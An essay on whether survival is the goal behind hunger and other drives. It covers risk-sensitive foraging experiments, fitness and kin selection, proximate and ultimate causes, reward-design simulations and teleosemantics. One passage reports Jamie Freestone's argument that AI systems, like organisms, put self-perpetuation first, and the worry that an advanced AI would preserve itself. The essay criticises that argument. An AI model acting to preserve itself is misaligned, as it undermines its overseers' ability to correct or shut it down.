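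The sharp line at 4 units exists only at the last moment of the last day. Earlier in the day, a bird below the line still has time to cross it, so its state has some value. And if the bird must survive a series of nights, 6 units at dusk are better than 4, because it will start the next morning with more reserves left. The value of reserves then rises in a curve, with each extra unit adding less than the one before.

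### Hunger against fear

The same method can compare food with predators. A thin bird is sitting in a hedge, and there is food in the open, where a hawk hunts. If the bird stays in the hedge, its chance of surviving the winter is 0.50. If it eats and gets back, its chance is 0.53. Let r be the probability that the hawk catches it while it feeds. Going out gives it an overall chance of (1 − r) × 0.53, and this equals 0.50 when

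r = 1 − 0.50/0.53 ≈ 0.057

The meal is therefore worth up to about a 5.7 per cent risk of death to the thin bird. For a fat bird in the same hedge, the meal might raise the chance of surviving the winter only from 0.900 to 0.901, so by the same calculation it is worth a risk of about 0.1 per cent. If a hawk has a 2 per cent chance of killing a bird that comes out to feed, the thin bird should come out and the fat one should stay in the hedge.

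Most of this fifty-fold difference comes from the food, which adds 0.03 to the thin bird's chance of living until spring and 0.001 to the fat bird's. The rest arises because the thin bird has less to lose, since its chance in the hedge is only 0.50, compared with 0.900 for the fat bird.

A single goal can therefore determine the trade-off between hunger and fear. Selection for survival could produce a bird whose fear gives way to hunger at about the right point, even if the bird has no idea of winter or death. This does not show whether the bird itself wants to survive. The right trade-off depends on the bird's surroundings as well as its reserves, because a longer night or a milder winter would change the four probabilities. An animal's drives may therefore reflect a trade-off that suited its ancestors but no longer suits it.

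### The energy-budget rule

Biologists have tested this approach mainly on choices between steady and variable sources of food. An animal shows *risk-sensitive foraging* if its choices depend on how much the food varies as well as on its average amount. "Risk" in this literature means variation in food, not danger from predators.

The standard model, which David Stephens published in 1981, concerns a small bird that must reach a certain level of reserves by dusk. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, go through the derivation. Let the bird's reserves at dusk follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let R be the amount it needs. Its chance of surviving the night is

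1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ)/σ

and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The lower z is, the better the bird's chances. If the bird expects more than it needs, R − μ is negative, and a smaller σ lowers z further. If it expects less than it needs, R − μ is positive, and a larger σ brings z down towards zero. From this follows the *energy-budget rule*: given two sources of food with the same average, an animal should choose the steady one when it expects a surplus and the variable one when it expects a shortfall.

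This prediction is worth testing because it is hard to reach without considering survival. An animal that simply liked food would have no obvious reason to reverse its preference when the temperature fell.

### The junco experiments

Thomas Caraco and colleagues made the first direct test in 1980 with yellow-eyed juncos, which are small seed-eating sparrows. The same birds preferred a steady food supply when they could expect to meet their daily needs and a variable one when they couldn't. Caraco followed this with a larger experiment on a related species, reported in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (1981).

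Caraco kept four juncos in separate aviaries at 10 °C, with the lights on for ten hours a day. In these conditions, a junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day to keep its weight steady. It ate about 163 of them in the first ninety minutes, so when he took the food away at nine in the morning, the bird still needed about 602 more before the lights went out.

He then controlled how many seeds the bird could expect by evening. For a surplus, he waited one hour and then fed it 120 seeds an hour, which would give it 900. For a shortfall, he waited four hours and fed it 60 an hour, which would total 270. For a balanced budget, he waited two hours and fed it 90 an hour, which would total 585.

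Each experiment offered two feeding stations. One might always supply 3 seeds, for example, while the other supplied 0 or 6 with equal probability. The bird first made 24 visits on which only one station had food, so that it could learn what each supplied. It then made 25 free choices, and Caraco counted 18 or more visits to one station as a preference. The results were:

| Expected budget | Experiments | Preferred steady food | No preference | Preferred variable food |
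|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus | 34 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Balance | 30 | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Shortfall | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The reversal between surplus and shortfall is striking, and Caraco had predicted it. But 84 experiments on four birds are much weaker evidence about juncos in general than experiments on 84 birds would be. In *Risky Theories*, Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) also point out a flaw in the design. To hold each bird's intake at the planned rate, Caraco made the bird wait longer after a large reward than after a small one, so the variable station had variable delays as well as variable amounts. Animals usually prefer variable delays, for reasons that may have nothing to do with starvation. The flaw affected both conditions, but probably the shortfall more, since a bird would wait about six minutes after 6 seeds at 60 seeds an hour, compared with about three minutes at 120.

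Caraco and colleagues removed this problem in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the feeding rate. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between a station that always gave 4 seeds and one that gave 1 or 7 with equal probability. They preferred the steady station at 19 °C and the variable one at 1 °C, when they needed more energy to keep warm. The seeds and waiting times were the same at both temperatures, so the most natural explanation is that the birds' preference changed because they needed more energy.

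### Weaker support in later reviews

Results in other species have been weaker than in juncos. Kacelnik and Bateson collected 59 studies of 28 species. Nineteen varied the amount of food and manipulated the animals' energy budgets. Of these, fourteen found at least some shift in the predicted direction, but only eight found a complete switch from preferring steady food to preferring variable food. When the delay varied instead of the amount, no study found a convincing switch. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the effect was even less common than the published studies suggest, because experiments that find no effect are harder to publish.

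The evidence for the theory got weaker. Houston and Rosenström report that a 2013 review by Kacelnik and Claire El Mouden found the predicted switch in only 10 of 35 studies. They find no simple general account of risk-sensitive foraging that the evidence supports, and their conclusion carries some weight because Houston helped create the theory.

They also point out that rats often return to a variable source after a good result, and that monkeys and people often leave it after a bad one. But a bird that gambles because it expects a shortfall is worse off after a loss, so under the energy-budget rule it should never respond by switching to the steady source. The animals seem to respond to their latest result in a way the rule can't explain.

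A theory of perception explains some of the data without mentioning survival. By *Weber's law*, the larger two amounts are, the more they must differ for an animal to notice, so an animal remembers 7 seeds less precisely than 1. Suppose one station always gives 4 seeds, another gives 1 or 7 equally often, and the animal compares a random memory from each. Half the time it recalls 1 seed from the variable station, which is clearly fewer than 4. The other half it recalls 7, but imprecisely enough that this sometimes seems fewer than 4 as well. The steady station therefore wins more than half the comparisons. Shorter delays are better, so when the delay varies instead, the same imprecision favours the variable station. Kacelnik and Bateson considered this the only general explanation of why animals tend to dislike variable amounts and like variable delays, but conceded that only a theory based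 on fitness explained why hunger should change an animal's preference.

Lim and colleagues object that the theory of perception always predicts a dislike of variable amounts, and Houston and Rosenström list experiments in which pigeons, rats, gorillas, several kinds of monkey and people preferred variable amounts.

Defenders of the energy-budget rule can point out that many of its failures come from animals larger than a junco. A pigeon can live for a long time at 80 per cent of its normal weight, so a day's shortfall in a laboratory hardly threatens it. Lim and colleagues extend this defence by arguing that an animal's preference should be stronger when the choice has more effect on its chance of survival. Suppose a bird needs 1 unit and the variable source has a standard deviation of 0.33. If both sources average 1.1, the bird has about a 62 per cent chance of surviving on the variable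 source and is certain to survive on the steady one. If the average is 1.5, its chance on the variable source rises to about 94 per cent. At an average of 2.3 it is over 99.99 per cent, so there would be hardly any selection against choosing the variable source.

This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the rule harder to refute. When the difference in survival is small, Lim and colleagues allow animals to prefer steady food, prefer variable food or have no preference. A fair test therefore requires the experimenter to calculate beforehand how close each animal is to starvation, as Caraco did with his seed counts. Experimenters who decide only after a failed prediction that the animals were in no danger are repairing the theory as people once repaired lists of instincts.

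Whether a bird should gamble also depends on its environment. A reviewer of Caraco's 1981 paper suggested that his experiments resembled a good habitat that had suddenly deteriorated, and that birds in a permanently poor one might save energy instead of gambling. Selection acted on the juncos' ancestors in real winters, and an aviary may differ from those winters in ways that affect the choice.

These results cast little doubt on the claim that hunger spread because it made animals eat in time. They do count against the stronger claim that animals weigh each deficit and danger exactly as a calculation of survival would require. The calculation gives the trade-off between them that selection would favour if it could shape behaviour without limit, and real animals appear to follow it only roughly.

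### Where individual survival fails

In all the examples so far, the animal can gain only another day of life. If it can also breed, the act that gives it the best chance of survival may differ from the one that maximizes its fitness.

The fat bird in the hedge should accept only a 0.1 per cent risk of death for a meal that raises its chance of surviving the winter from 0.900 to 0.901. Suppose the bird is a female, and the extra fat would also let her raise an average of 2.2 young in spring instead of 2.0. Her expected number of young is 0.900 × 2.0 = 1.80 if she stays in the hedge and (1 − r) × 0.901 × 2.2 if she goes out, where r is the risk that the hawk kills her. These are equal when r is about 0.092, so selection would favour a bird that accepted up to a 9 per cent risk of death, about eighty times the risk she would accept if she cared only about staying alive.

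Breeding also changes how an animal should respond to variable food. In one of Houston and Rosenström's illustrations, an animal needs 4 units of food to survive the night, which has a value of 5, and 6 units to survive and breed immediately, which has a value of 7. It can choose a source that always gives 5 units, one that gives 4 or 6 with equal chances, or one that gives 2 or 8 with equal chances. The average values are 5 for the steady source, 6 for the moderately variable one and 3.5 for the highly variable one. If only survival mattered, the steady and moderately variable sources would be equally good, because the animal is certain to live on either. Counting reproduction as well makes the moderately variable one better. A model of this kind has helped to explain why rufous hummingbirds preferred a moderately variable source of food in experiments.

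In these cases a parent takes extra risks but still has something to gain from staying alive. Some animals breed in ways that are certain to kill them. Most Pacific salmon die within weeks of spawning, having used up their bodies in the journey upriver and in producing eggs or sperm. The expected number of offspring over a lifetime shows how this could evolve:

expected offspring = s₁b₁ + s₂b₂ + s₃b₃ + …

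where s₁ is the chance of being alive in the first breeding season, b₁ is the number of surviving offspring that a living animal produces in that season, and so on. Compare two inherited types of fish, both of which reach their first breeding season. One type spends everything on a single spawning, leaves 3 surviving offspring and dies. The other holds something back, leaves 1 surviving offspring a season and has a 50 per cent chance of living from one season to the next. The cautious type can expect 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 offspring, so the type that dies will spread even though its members live shorter lives. If the cautious fish had an 80 per cent chance of reaching each new season, they could expect 5 offspring, and selection would favour caution. Fatal breeding tends to pay when the parent would have had a poor chance of breeding again.

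Parental sacrifice can even override hunger, the drive that seems most obviously to serve survival. Females of many octopus species stop eating after they lay their eggs. They guard and clean the eggs for weeks or months and die around the time the eggs hatch. A theorist who derives hunger from reproduction can explain both why the octopus eats for most of her life and why she stops, while one who derives it from survival alone would have to treat her loss of appetite as a malfunction.

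An animal can also give up its life for relatives that are not its offspring. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually leaves her sting behind in its skin and soon dies. Workers leave few offspring, if any, so counting their own young can't explain this. William Hamilton provided the standard explanation in 1964. A tendency to help a relative can spread when

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their *relatedness*, roughly the chance that both carry a copy of a given gene from a recent common ancestor. For full siblings in most animals r is one half. If helping costs an animal one offspring and gives its sister three, then ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, so the tendency to help can spread. *Inclusive fitness* extends ordinary fitness to include these effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness.

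An experimenter who ignores an animal's relatives can misjudge the value of its food. Houston and Rosenström describe a study in which Mayack and Naug fed honeybees different amounts and measured how many survived 6 or 24 hours of starvation. Mayack and Naug treated the result as a measure of the value of food to a bee, but it measured only how much food contributes to a bee's survival. The fitness value of a worker's food also depends on how it affects her colony's growth, and the colony might do better if she used the food and died sooner.

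### Fitness in the place of survival

Biologists use fitness instead of survival because natural selection changes which genes are common, and an animal's survival affects this only if it helps spread copies of the animal's genes. The formula for expected offspring multiplies the chance of being alive at each age by the number of offspring produced at that age. An extra year in which an animal neither breeds nor helps a relative adds nothing to its fitness. Fitness also explains drives that survival does not, such as sexual desire, which exposes animals to fights, predators and disease. An animal without it would often live longer.

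Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, examines how biologists treat fitness as an organism's goal. They often describe an animal as if it were an agent trying to leave as many descendants as possible, with finding food, attracting mates and raising young as means to that end. Okasha thinks this language is usually metaphorical but still useful. It implies that the organism has a *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they all contributed to its fitness. If so, fitness comes close to what the old theorists of instinct were looking for, at least as an explanation of where drives came from.

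No single goal of an organism explains all of its evolved traits and behaviour. Okasha gives the example of a fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*. Some males carry a version of the X chromosome whose genes stop them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These males produce far fewer usable sperm, but all of those sperm carry the X, so the trait spreads even though it harms the fly. In another of his examples, a parasite makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat the ant and so carry the parasite to the next stage of its life. The climbing serves the parasite's fitness, not the ant's. Okasha considers such cases exceptions, because organisms have evolved ways of suppressing most conflicts among their own genes.

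Hamidi and Deacon raise a broader doubt about using fitness as a common measure. They describe an organism's final goal as surviving long enough to replicate, and its bodily drives as means to that goal. But they argue that the goal is a minimum standard and does not rank all outcomes. Evolution has produced both grass and grasshoppers, and neither is a better solution than the other. This is a fair point about comparing different ways of life, but McNamara and Houston's method doesn't need such a comparison. It ranks the acts open to one animal in one state by how many offspring the animal can expect from each. The thin bird can expect a different number if it stays in the hedge than if it goes out to feed.

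If fitness replaces survival as the basis for explaining drives, survival is no longer the ultimate goal. It becomes a means to fitness, which is itself an end only in a metaphorical sense. Survival still matters greatly for most of an animal's life, because a dead animal usually can't breed or help its relatives. In a winter without breeding, it may even be a perfect substitute for fitness. But it fails as a substitute for the salmon, the octopus and the bee, because natural selection, which shaped their drives, never favoured long life for its own sake.

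Defending the claim by pointing to the survival of the salmon's genes or species changes whose survival is at issue. The original proposal was attractive because an agent might recognise her own survival as something she cares about. The survival of her genes is a different goal, and acts that serve it can shorten her life. The woman with the free year may still put her own survival first, but she can't defend that choice by saying that all her drives were for keeping her alive.

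## Whether the agent itself has the goal that shaped its drives

When a honeybee dies from stinging a badger, the benefit to her colony explains why worker bees sting. We don't need to suppose that she weighed her life against her sisters'. People do have aims and can report some of them, so with people it is more tempting to infer the motivational claim from the explanatory one. If hunger spread because it kept people's ancestors alive, we might conclude that a hungry woman really wants to stay alive, even if she thinks she wants soup.

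### How a behaviour works and why it evolved

The biologist Ernst Mayr gave the standard warning against this inference in *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). A warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire began its flight south on the night of 25 August, and Mayr asked why. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air with northerly winds set it off that night. Mayr called causes of this kind *proximate*. Another answer is that warblers eat insects, so those that stayed in New Hampshire for the winter would have starved, and the tendency to leave spread. He called causes of this kind *ultimate*. Both answers are true, and they don't compete. (The word "ultimate" is unfortunate here, since an ultimate cause in Mayr's sense is not an ultimate goal.)

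Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behaviour, distinguished four questions about a behaviour in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963): what triggers it, how it develops during an animal's life, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. His group had studied black-headed gulls, which carry the empty shell away from the nest after a chick hatches. When the group placed broken shells beside some eggs, predators took more of those eggs than of eggs lying alone, so removing the shell protects the brood. But gulls also carried off suitably shaped dummies. They seem to respond to the look of the object, without thinking about predators.

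A behaviour's goal can even differ from its evolved function. Okasha discusses plankton that rise and sink in the water over a day. They move to keep the light around them roughly constant, as an experimenter can confirm with a lamp. This probably benefits them by keeping them away from predators. If "goal" means the condition that steers the movement, their goal is a certain level of light, and their safety is a by-product.

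To find out what an animal wants, an experimenter has to change what its behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. Okasha describes such a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unattractive. If the rat stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food. If it keeps pressing, the pressing was only a habit.

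The same test applies to survival. A diabetic who learns that cake will harm her still finds it delicious. She may refuse it because she wants to live, but then her wish to live is opposing her appetite, so that wish can hardly be what produces the appetite.

### Adaptations and the pursuit of fitness

Some biologists and anthropologists have nevertheless treated people as if they pursued fitness. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that varied ways of living together might all follow from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". Researchers who take this view look for ways in which people's present behaviour raises their present fitness.

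Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, objected that this research addresses the wrong question. An *adaptation* is a trait that spread because of a particular effect it had in the past, whereas a trait is *adaptive* if it promotes fitness now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is currently adaptive. It presumably led people to ripe fruit when sugar was scarce, and it now leads them to soft drinks.

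Symons's most striking case is tobacco among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. The anthropologist Robert Bailey reported that about half of Efe men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. He had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back, for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Among the men, smokers tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to marry. Symons saw no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive, because tobacco had only recently reached the Efe. The drug acts on brain mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. A researcher who expects behaviour to maximise fitness, by contrast, has to look for some hidden benefit of smoking.

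In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) explained the mistake behind Dunbar's rule. Some animals contain mechanisms that compare the state of the world with a goal and act to close the gap. Natural selection also involves feedback, since designs that work well become more common, so it resembles a search for fitness. People can easily confuse the two and credit the animal with the "goal" of the process that shaped it. Tooby and Cosmides thought people are prone to this mistake because they are so used to explaining each other's behavior by aims and intentions. They noted that even physicists will say informally that a muon "wants" to decay.

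LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the view that organisms are "adaptation-executers rather than … fitness-maximizers", and applies it to taste. People who live on cheeseburgers mostly keep liking them. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

An agent can execute a mechanism and still pursue a goal. A chess program does nothing but execute instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it plays to win, because it evaluates positions by how likely they are to lead to a win. It therefore tends to choose winning moves even in positions nobody has seen before. Human appetites, by contrast, keep leading people in new surroundings to what used to correlate with fitness, even where it no longer does.

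Contraception is the clearest example. Couples who wanted sex only as a means to descendants would use contraception only to space their children, and men with the same goal would compete to donate to sperm banks. Most people who use contraception want sex without having a child for the time being. This is strong evidence against fitness as their goal, but not against survival, since avoiding pregnancy also spares a woman the dangers of childbirth. The taste for sugar and the Efe's use of tobacco are better evidence about survival, because in those cases people follow their appetites even though doing so harms their health.

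### One process, many wants

If selection favoured only fitness, it may seem odd that it didn't produce creatures that wanted only fitness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, discussed this puzzle in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). He accepted that such a creature is possible in principle. It would eat even without a separate drive to do so, as long as it knew that starving would prevent it from reproducing.

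He bases his answer on the fact that animals were learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. No early animal could work out that eating sugary food in autumn would put on fat, and that the fat would carry it through the winter to mate in spring. But it liked the taste of apples, so it only had to learn where to find more of them. Such rewards are useful to a simple brain because they correlate with fitness over a lifetime and with the animal's own actions over minutes.

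When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already enjoyed. Yudkowsky argued that adding planning to the existing rewards was a far smaller change than replacing them all with a single desire for descendants, and evolution proceeds by small changes. Also, nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness until the twentieth century. Yudkowsky wrote, "One pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire". A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes. People want sweet food, sex, status, music and the company of their children, whether or not these things lead to more descendants.

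The essay gives a plausible history but no experiments to support it. Its argument is stronger against a goal of inclusive fitness than against a goal of survival, which is a much less abstract idea. A ten-year-old understands death, and most people don't want to die. Yudkowsky's argument is compatible with a desire for survival among the shards, but it makes it unlikely that the other desires derive from that one, because most of the rewards evolved before any animal could think about its own death.

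### The reward that made simulated agents fittest

Computer simulations show that a creature with one goal need not be better when its ability to learn is limited, although Yudkowsky's explanation suggests that such a creature would have been better if evolution could have built it. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished a *fitness function*, which scores an agent's whole life from outside, from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each situation the agent is in. The agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. The researchers asked which reward function gives an agent the highest fitness.

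In one simulation, the agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of six squares by six, with barriers it has to walk around. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and their places change from one simulated life to the next. Each step on which the agent is not hungry adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing. But a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and the best of them assigned these rewards:

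| State of the agent | Addition to fitness | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

When the agent is hungry, as it nearly always is, it receives 0.04 less reward if it is also thirsty, although relieving thirst adds nothing to fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone contained some penalty of this kind. But when the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent spent so much time getting water that it didn't eat enough.

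In another of their simulations, food is inside boxes that the agent must open, and in one version the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function made being hungry beside a half-open box slightly less unpleasant than being hungry anywhere else. Agents with this reward opened empty boxes, much as if they were playing, and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared. Agents with rewards based only on fitness still had to learn that opening a box leads to food.

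The gap was widest in a later experiment by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). The agent looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the agent can see it only when standing on the same square. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent plans its moves using a model of the world that it learns as it goes. The model is based on the false assumption that only what the agent can observe now matters, so it keeps predicting food where the agent has found food before.

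The candidate rewards combined eating with doing something the agent had not done lately. The best combination was

reward = 0.147 × F + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where F is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action from the same situation. An action it has not taken there for 20 steps therefore brings about 0.94, over six times the reward for a worm. These are the average results over 200 simulated worlds:

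| What the agent finds rewarding | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating a little, neglected actions a lot | 408.7 |

The agent whose only goal was what counted as fitness got stuck waiting for food in the wrong place and did far worse than an agent with no goal.

The best reward couldn't have done worse than the fitness-based one, which was among the candidates, so the informative result is how much better it did and in what way. Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage to the agents' limitations. An agent with enough time, a stable world and an adequate picture of that world would learn the fittest behaviour from a simple fitness-based reward. The researchers also chose by hand which features a reward could depend on. The agents can't starve, so the simulations bear on survival only by analogy. But every real animal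 has a short life and sees only part of its surroundings, so separate desires for food, water and unexplored places may serve its fitness better than a desire for fitness would.

In those experiments, researchers searched for the best reward. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) left the search to simulated natural selection. Each organism inherited one network that rated its situation as good or bad, and another that chose its actions and learned during its life to bring about situations with higher ratings. Nobody specified what the organisms should rate highly. An organism with badly mistaken ratings would learn to do the wrong things, and would tend to die before passing them on. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted to the end of the simulation more often than populations that did only one. Selection for survival and reproduction had produced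 useful ratings, even though nobody had given the organisms survival as a goal.

### The case for self-perpetuation as the only goal

Jamie Freestone defends the opposite view in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was responding to the worry that an advanced AI would try to preserve itself as a means to whatever goal its makers gave it. Freestone thinks that, for both AI systems and organisms, self-perpetuation instead comes first, and any other apparent goal exists only because it helps the system or organism continue.

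Freestone's argument starts from the fact that nothing can pursue a goal unless it lasts long enough to do so, though an organism could in principle perpetuate itself and do nothing else. Over time, whatever neglects its own continuation disappears, along with its other habits. The behaviour that remains is therefore behaviour that contributed to continuation, or at least didn't prevent it. His example is a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria glow only when they detect a chemical signal that many of them are packed together, as they are in the squid's light organ. Their light hides the squid's silhouette from predators below, and the squid feeds them sugar, so it would be odd to say that the bacteria survive in order to glow.

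He admits that his central claim, that things which fail to last don't last, is tautological, and adds that it is hard to deny. Both points are right, and they limit what the claim can establish. It is true of pebbles as well as people, and nobody infers from it that pebbles are trying to last.

The argument that survival must be the purpose of an activity because the activity requires it is also weak. A woman has to be alive to play chess, but she also has to breathe, and breathing isn't the aim of her game. Selection removes behaviour that is fatal too early and too often, but not all the behaviour that remains serves survival. A taste for chess, or for sugar in moderation, can last indefinitely without helping anybody to live if it doesn't do too much harm.

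Freestone doesn't hold the motivational claim. He thinks that goals, including survival, are to some extent illusory, and that even the behaviour of the "higher" animals is not really directed at anything. On that view, the hungry woman wants neither survival nor soup, so his theory can't help someone who hopes to find in survival an aim that she already has.

He also lists some awkward cases. Predators may eat so much of their prey that their own numbers collapse, a parasite may be so virulent that it dies out with its host, and people have built weapons that could destroy humanity. An AI, he adds, might put everything into a doomed project and then stop. These cases fit his tautology, since what fails to perpetuate itself does disappear. But by listing them he concedes that an agent can, at least for a time, pursue something at the expense of its own survival.

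### Hunger strikes, chastity and suicide

People are harder cases, because they sometimes deliberately act against survival or reproduction. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, demanding among other things the right to wear their own clothes. Many hunger strikers may still want to survive, and be bargaining in the hope that the government will give in before they die. But that is a poor explanation for the six men who joined the strike after Bobby Sands, the first of the ten, had died without winning the demands. They had good reason to expect death, and could have stayed alive by eating, as other prisoners did.

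Perhaps the men acted for the survival of their movement or their people, as the defender may then say, but that again changes whose survival is at issue. Or he may say that loyalty to a group kept people's ancestors alive. That could well be true, and it would explain how such loyalty came to exist, but it wouldn't mean that each man was loyal to his own survival.

A vow of chastity is a different sort of test because it threatens fitness but not survival. It may even help a person survive. The demographer Marc Luy found that Bavarian monks lived longer than German men in general. Chastity therefore counts against the claim that people want descendants, unless the monk helps his relatives have more of them, but it doesn't count against the claim that people want to survive.

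Evolutionary fitness sometimes seems to shape what people do without being their goal. Alberto Micheletti and colleagues (2022), in *Religious Celibacy Brings Inclusive Fitness Benefits*, studied villages in western China where families used to send a son to a Tibetan Buddhist monastery, and found that men with a monk for a brother had more children. If they are right, fitness helps explain why the custom lasted. But a monk who prays for enlightenment is not trying to have more nephews and nieces, and he would presumably keep his vow if he had no brothers.

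Suicide is the clearest case against the motivational claim, because a person cannot end her life as a means to her own survival. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people a year die this way. Many of them are ill, and illness can change what a person wants. Since the motivational claim is about what agents want, these cases count against it even if, as a defender can reasonably say, something has gone wrong with the mechanisms that normally keep people alive. Pain probably evolved because it makes animals avoid injury. Someone in unrelenting pain may come to want relief more than life, and she then wants relief as a final end, since she doesn't want it for the sake of surviving.

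None of this refutes the weaker claims that most people want very much to survive and that heritable tendencies to early death are rare. To test a stronger claim, a defender would have to say beforehand whose survival he means and what the agent would do if she wanted only that. He could predict, for example, that a person who is convinced two courses are equally safe will not care which she follows. If the woman with the free year still prefers Portuguese to the sofa when she knows both are equally safe, the prediction is wrong. If the defender replies that some deeper part of her must think Portuguese safer, his claim can no longer be tested.

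The version about selection is harder to refute, because "self" can mean a person, a family, a gene or a movement. A counterexample would be a heritable behaviour that lasted for many generations while harming everything that could be said to perpetuate itself. One would be very hard to find, since a theorist can nearly always name something that benefited, such as the parasite that infected the ant.

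### What hunger is about

The discussion so far assumes that the hungry woman wants soup because soup is what she thinks of and looks for, which some philosophers would question. *Teleosemantics* is a family of theories that explain what mental states are about by what they evolved to do. On these theories, a desire is for whatever result selection favoured it for producing. If hunger spread because it kept people alive, the woman might want to survive without knowing that this is what her hunger is for.

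But hunger has a chain of useful results. An ancestor's craving for fruit led her to taste something sweet and swallow sugar, which nourished her and so kept her alive to raise children. Okasha points out that if a late effect in such a chain brought an advantage, so did the earlier effects that led to it, and that choosing one of them as *the* function is partly a matter of convention. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this a general objection to teleosemantics. Where sweetness and nourishment always came together, selection for one was selection for the other, so we can't tell from the history of selection which the desire was about. Artificial sweetener now separates them, and it is unclear whether a woman who craves something sweet and drinks a diet cola has got what she wanted.

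In *Biosemantics* (1989), a standard statement of the approach, Ruth Millikan works out what a mental state represents by looking at the mechanisms that use it. A frog flicks its tongue at small dark moving things, and will swallow lead pellets rolled past it. Its digestive system can use flies but not pellets, so Millikan says that the signal behind the tongue-flick represents food, and that a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. The same approach suggests that hunger is for food, and that diet cola doesn't satisfy it. Millikan says the signal represents food rather than survival because she looks for the most direct explanation of how the mechanisms did their job, and digestion needs food before it can keep anything alive.

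In *Intentionality and Teleological Error* (1992), Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's approach with an invented animal, the kimu. The kimu likes red, so every morning it climbs a hill to look at the sunrise. The liking for red spreads because the hill happens to be free of snorfs, which hunt kimus in the valley at dawn. Millikan's approach seems to imply that the kimu's inner state is about the absence of snorfs. But a kimu may never have met a snorf and couldn't recognise one, so it seems much more natural to say that it wants to see something red. A follower of Millikan can accept the odd result and argue that intuitions about imaginary animals are weak evidence, but the kimu's case is uncomfortably close to that of a person who is supposed to want survival whenever she wants sugar.

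David Papineau, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (1998), looks instead at how desires work together with beliefs. A woman who craves something sweet uses her beliefs about where to find sweet things. If she learns that the bakery is shut, she goes to the greengrocer. She doesn't need any beliefs about glucose or life expectancy, and changing any she has would not change the craving. She desires the result that her beliefs help her reach, and her beliefs don't guide what follows from it. For animals too simple to have beliefs and desires, Papineau accepts that there may be no fact about which link in the chain a state is about.

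This fits the woman better than Millikan's approach does. Its drawback is that what hunger is about will depend on how an agent's beliefs are organised, so it may be about one thing in a frog, if it is about anything, and another in a dietitian. Both theories also face an older objection from Donald Davidson's story of the Swampman, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles an exact copy of a living man. If Swampman's stomach is empty, he will head for the kitchen, but he has no evolutionary history, so a theory that defines desires by their history implies that he doesn't want anything to eat.

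Whichever theory is right, hunger is unlikely to be a desire for survival. Selection favoured survival only as a means to fitness, so anyone who looks beyond food for the object of hunger has no reason to stop at survival. And if hunger, thirst and fear were all desires for survival, they would be the same desire, which could not explain why a hungry man goes to the bakery and a thirsty one to the tap.

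A person can want survival itself, as the seasick sailor did when he forced down his biscuit without any appetite. His beliefs about what keeps a body alive guided that desire, and it would have made him take medicine just as readily, which hunger would not have done.

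## How much the goal of survival would decide

Suppose the woman with the free year is like the seasick sailor and wants to stay alive for its own sake. How many of her choices that would settle depends on whether she wants simply to stay alive or to have the best possible chance of staying alive. These goals have very different consequences, though they sound the same.

### Essential variables and viable states

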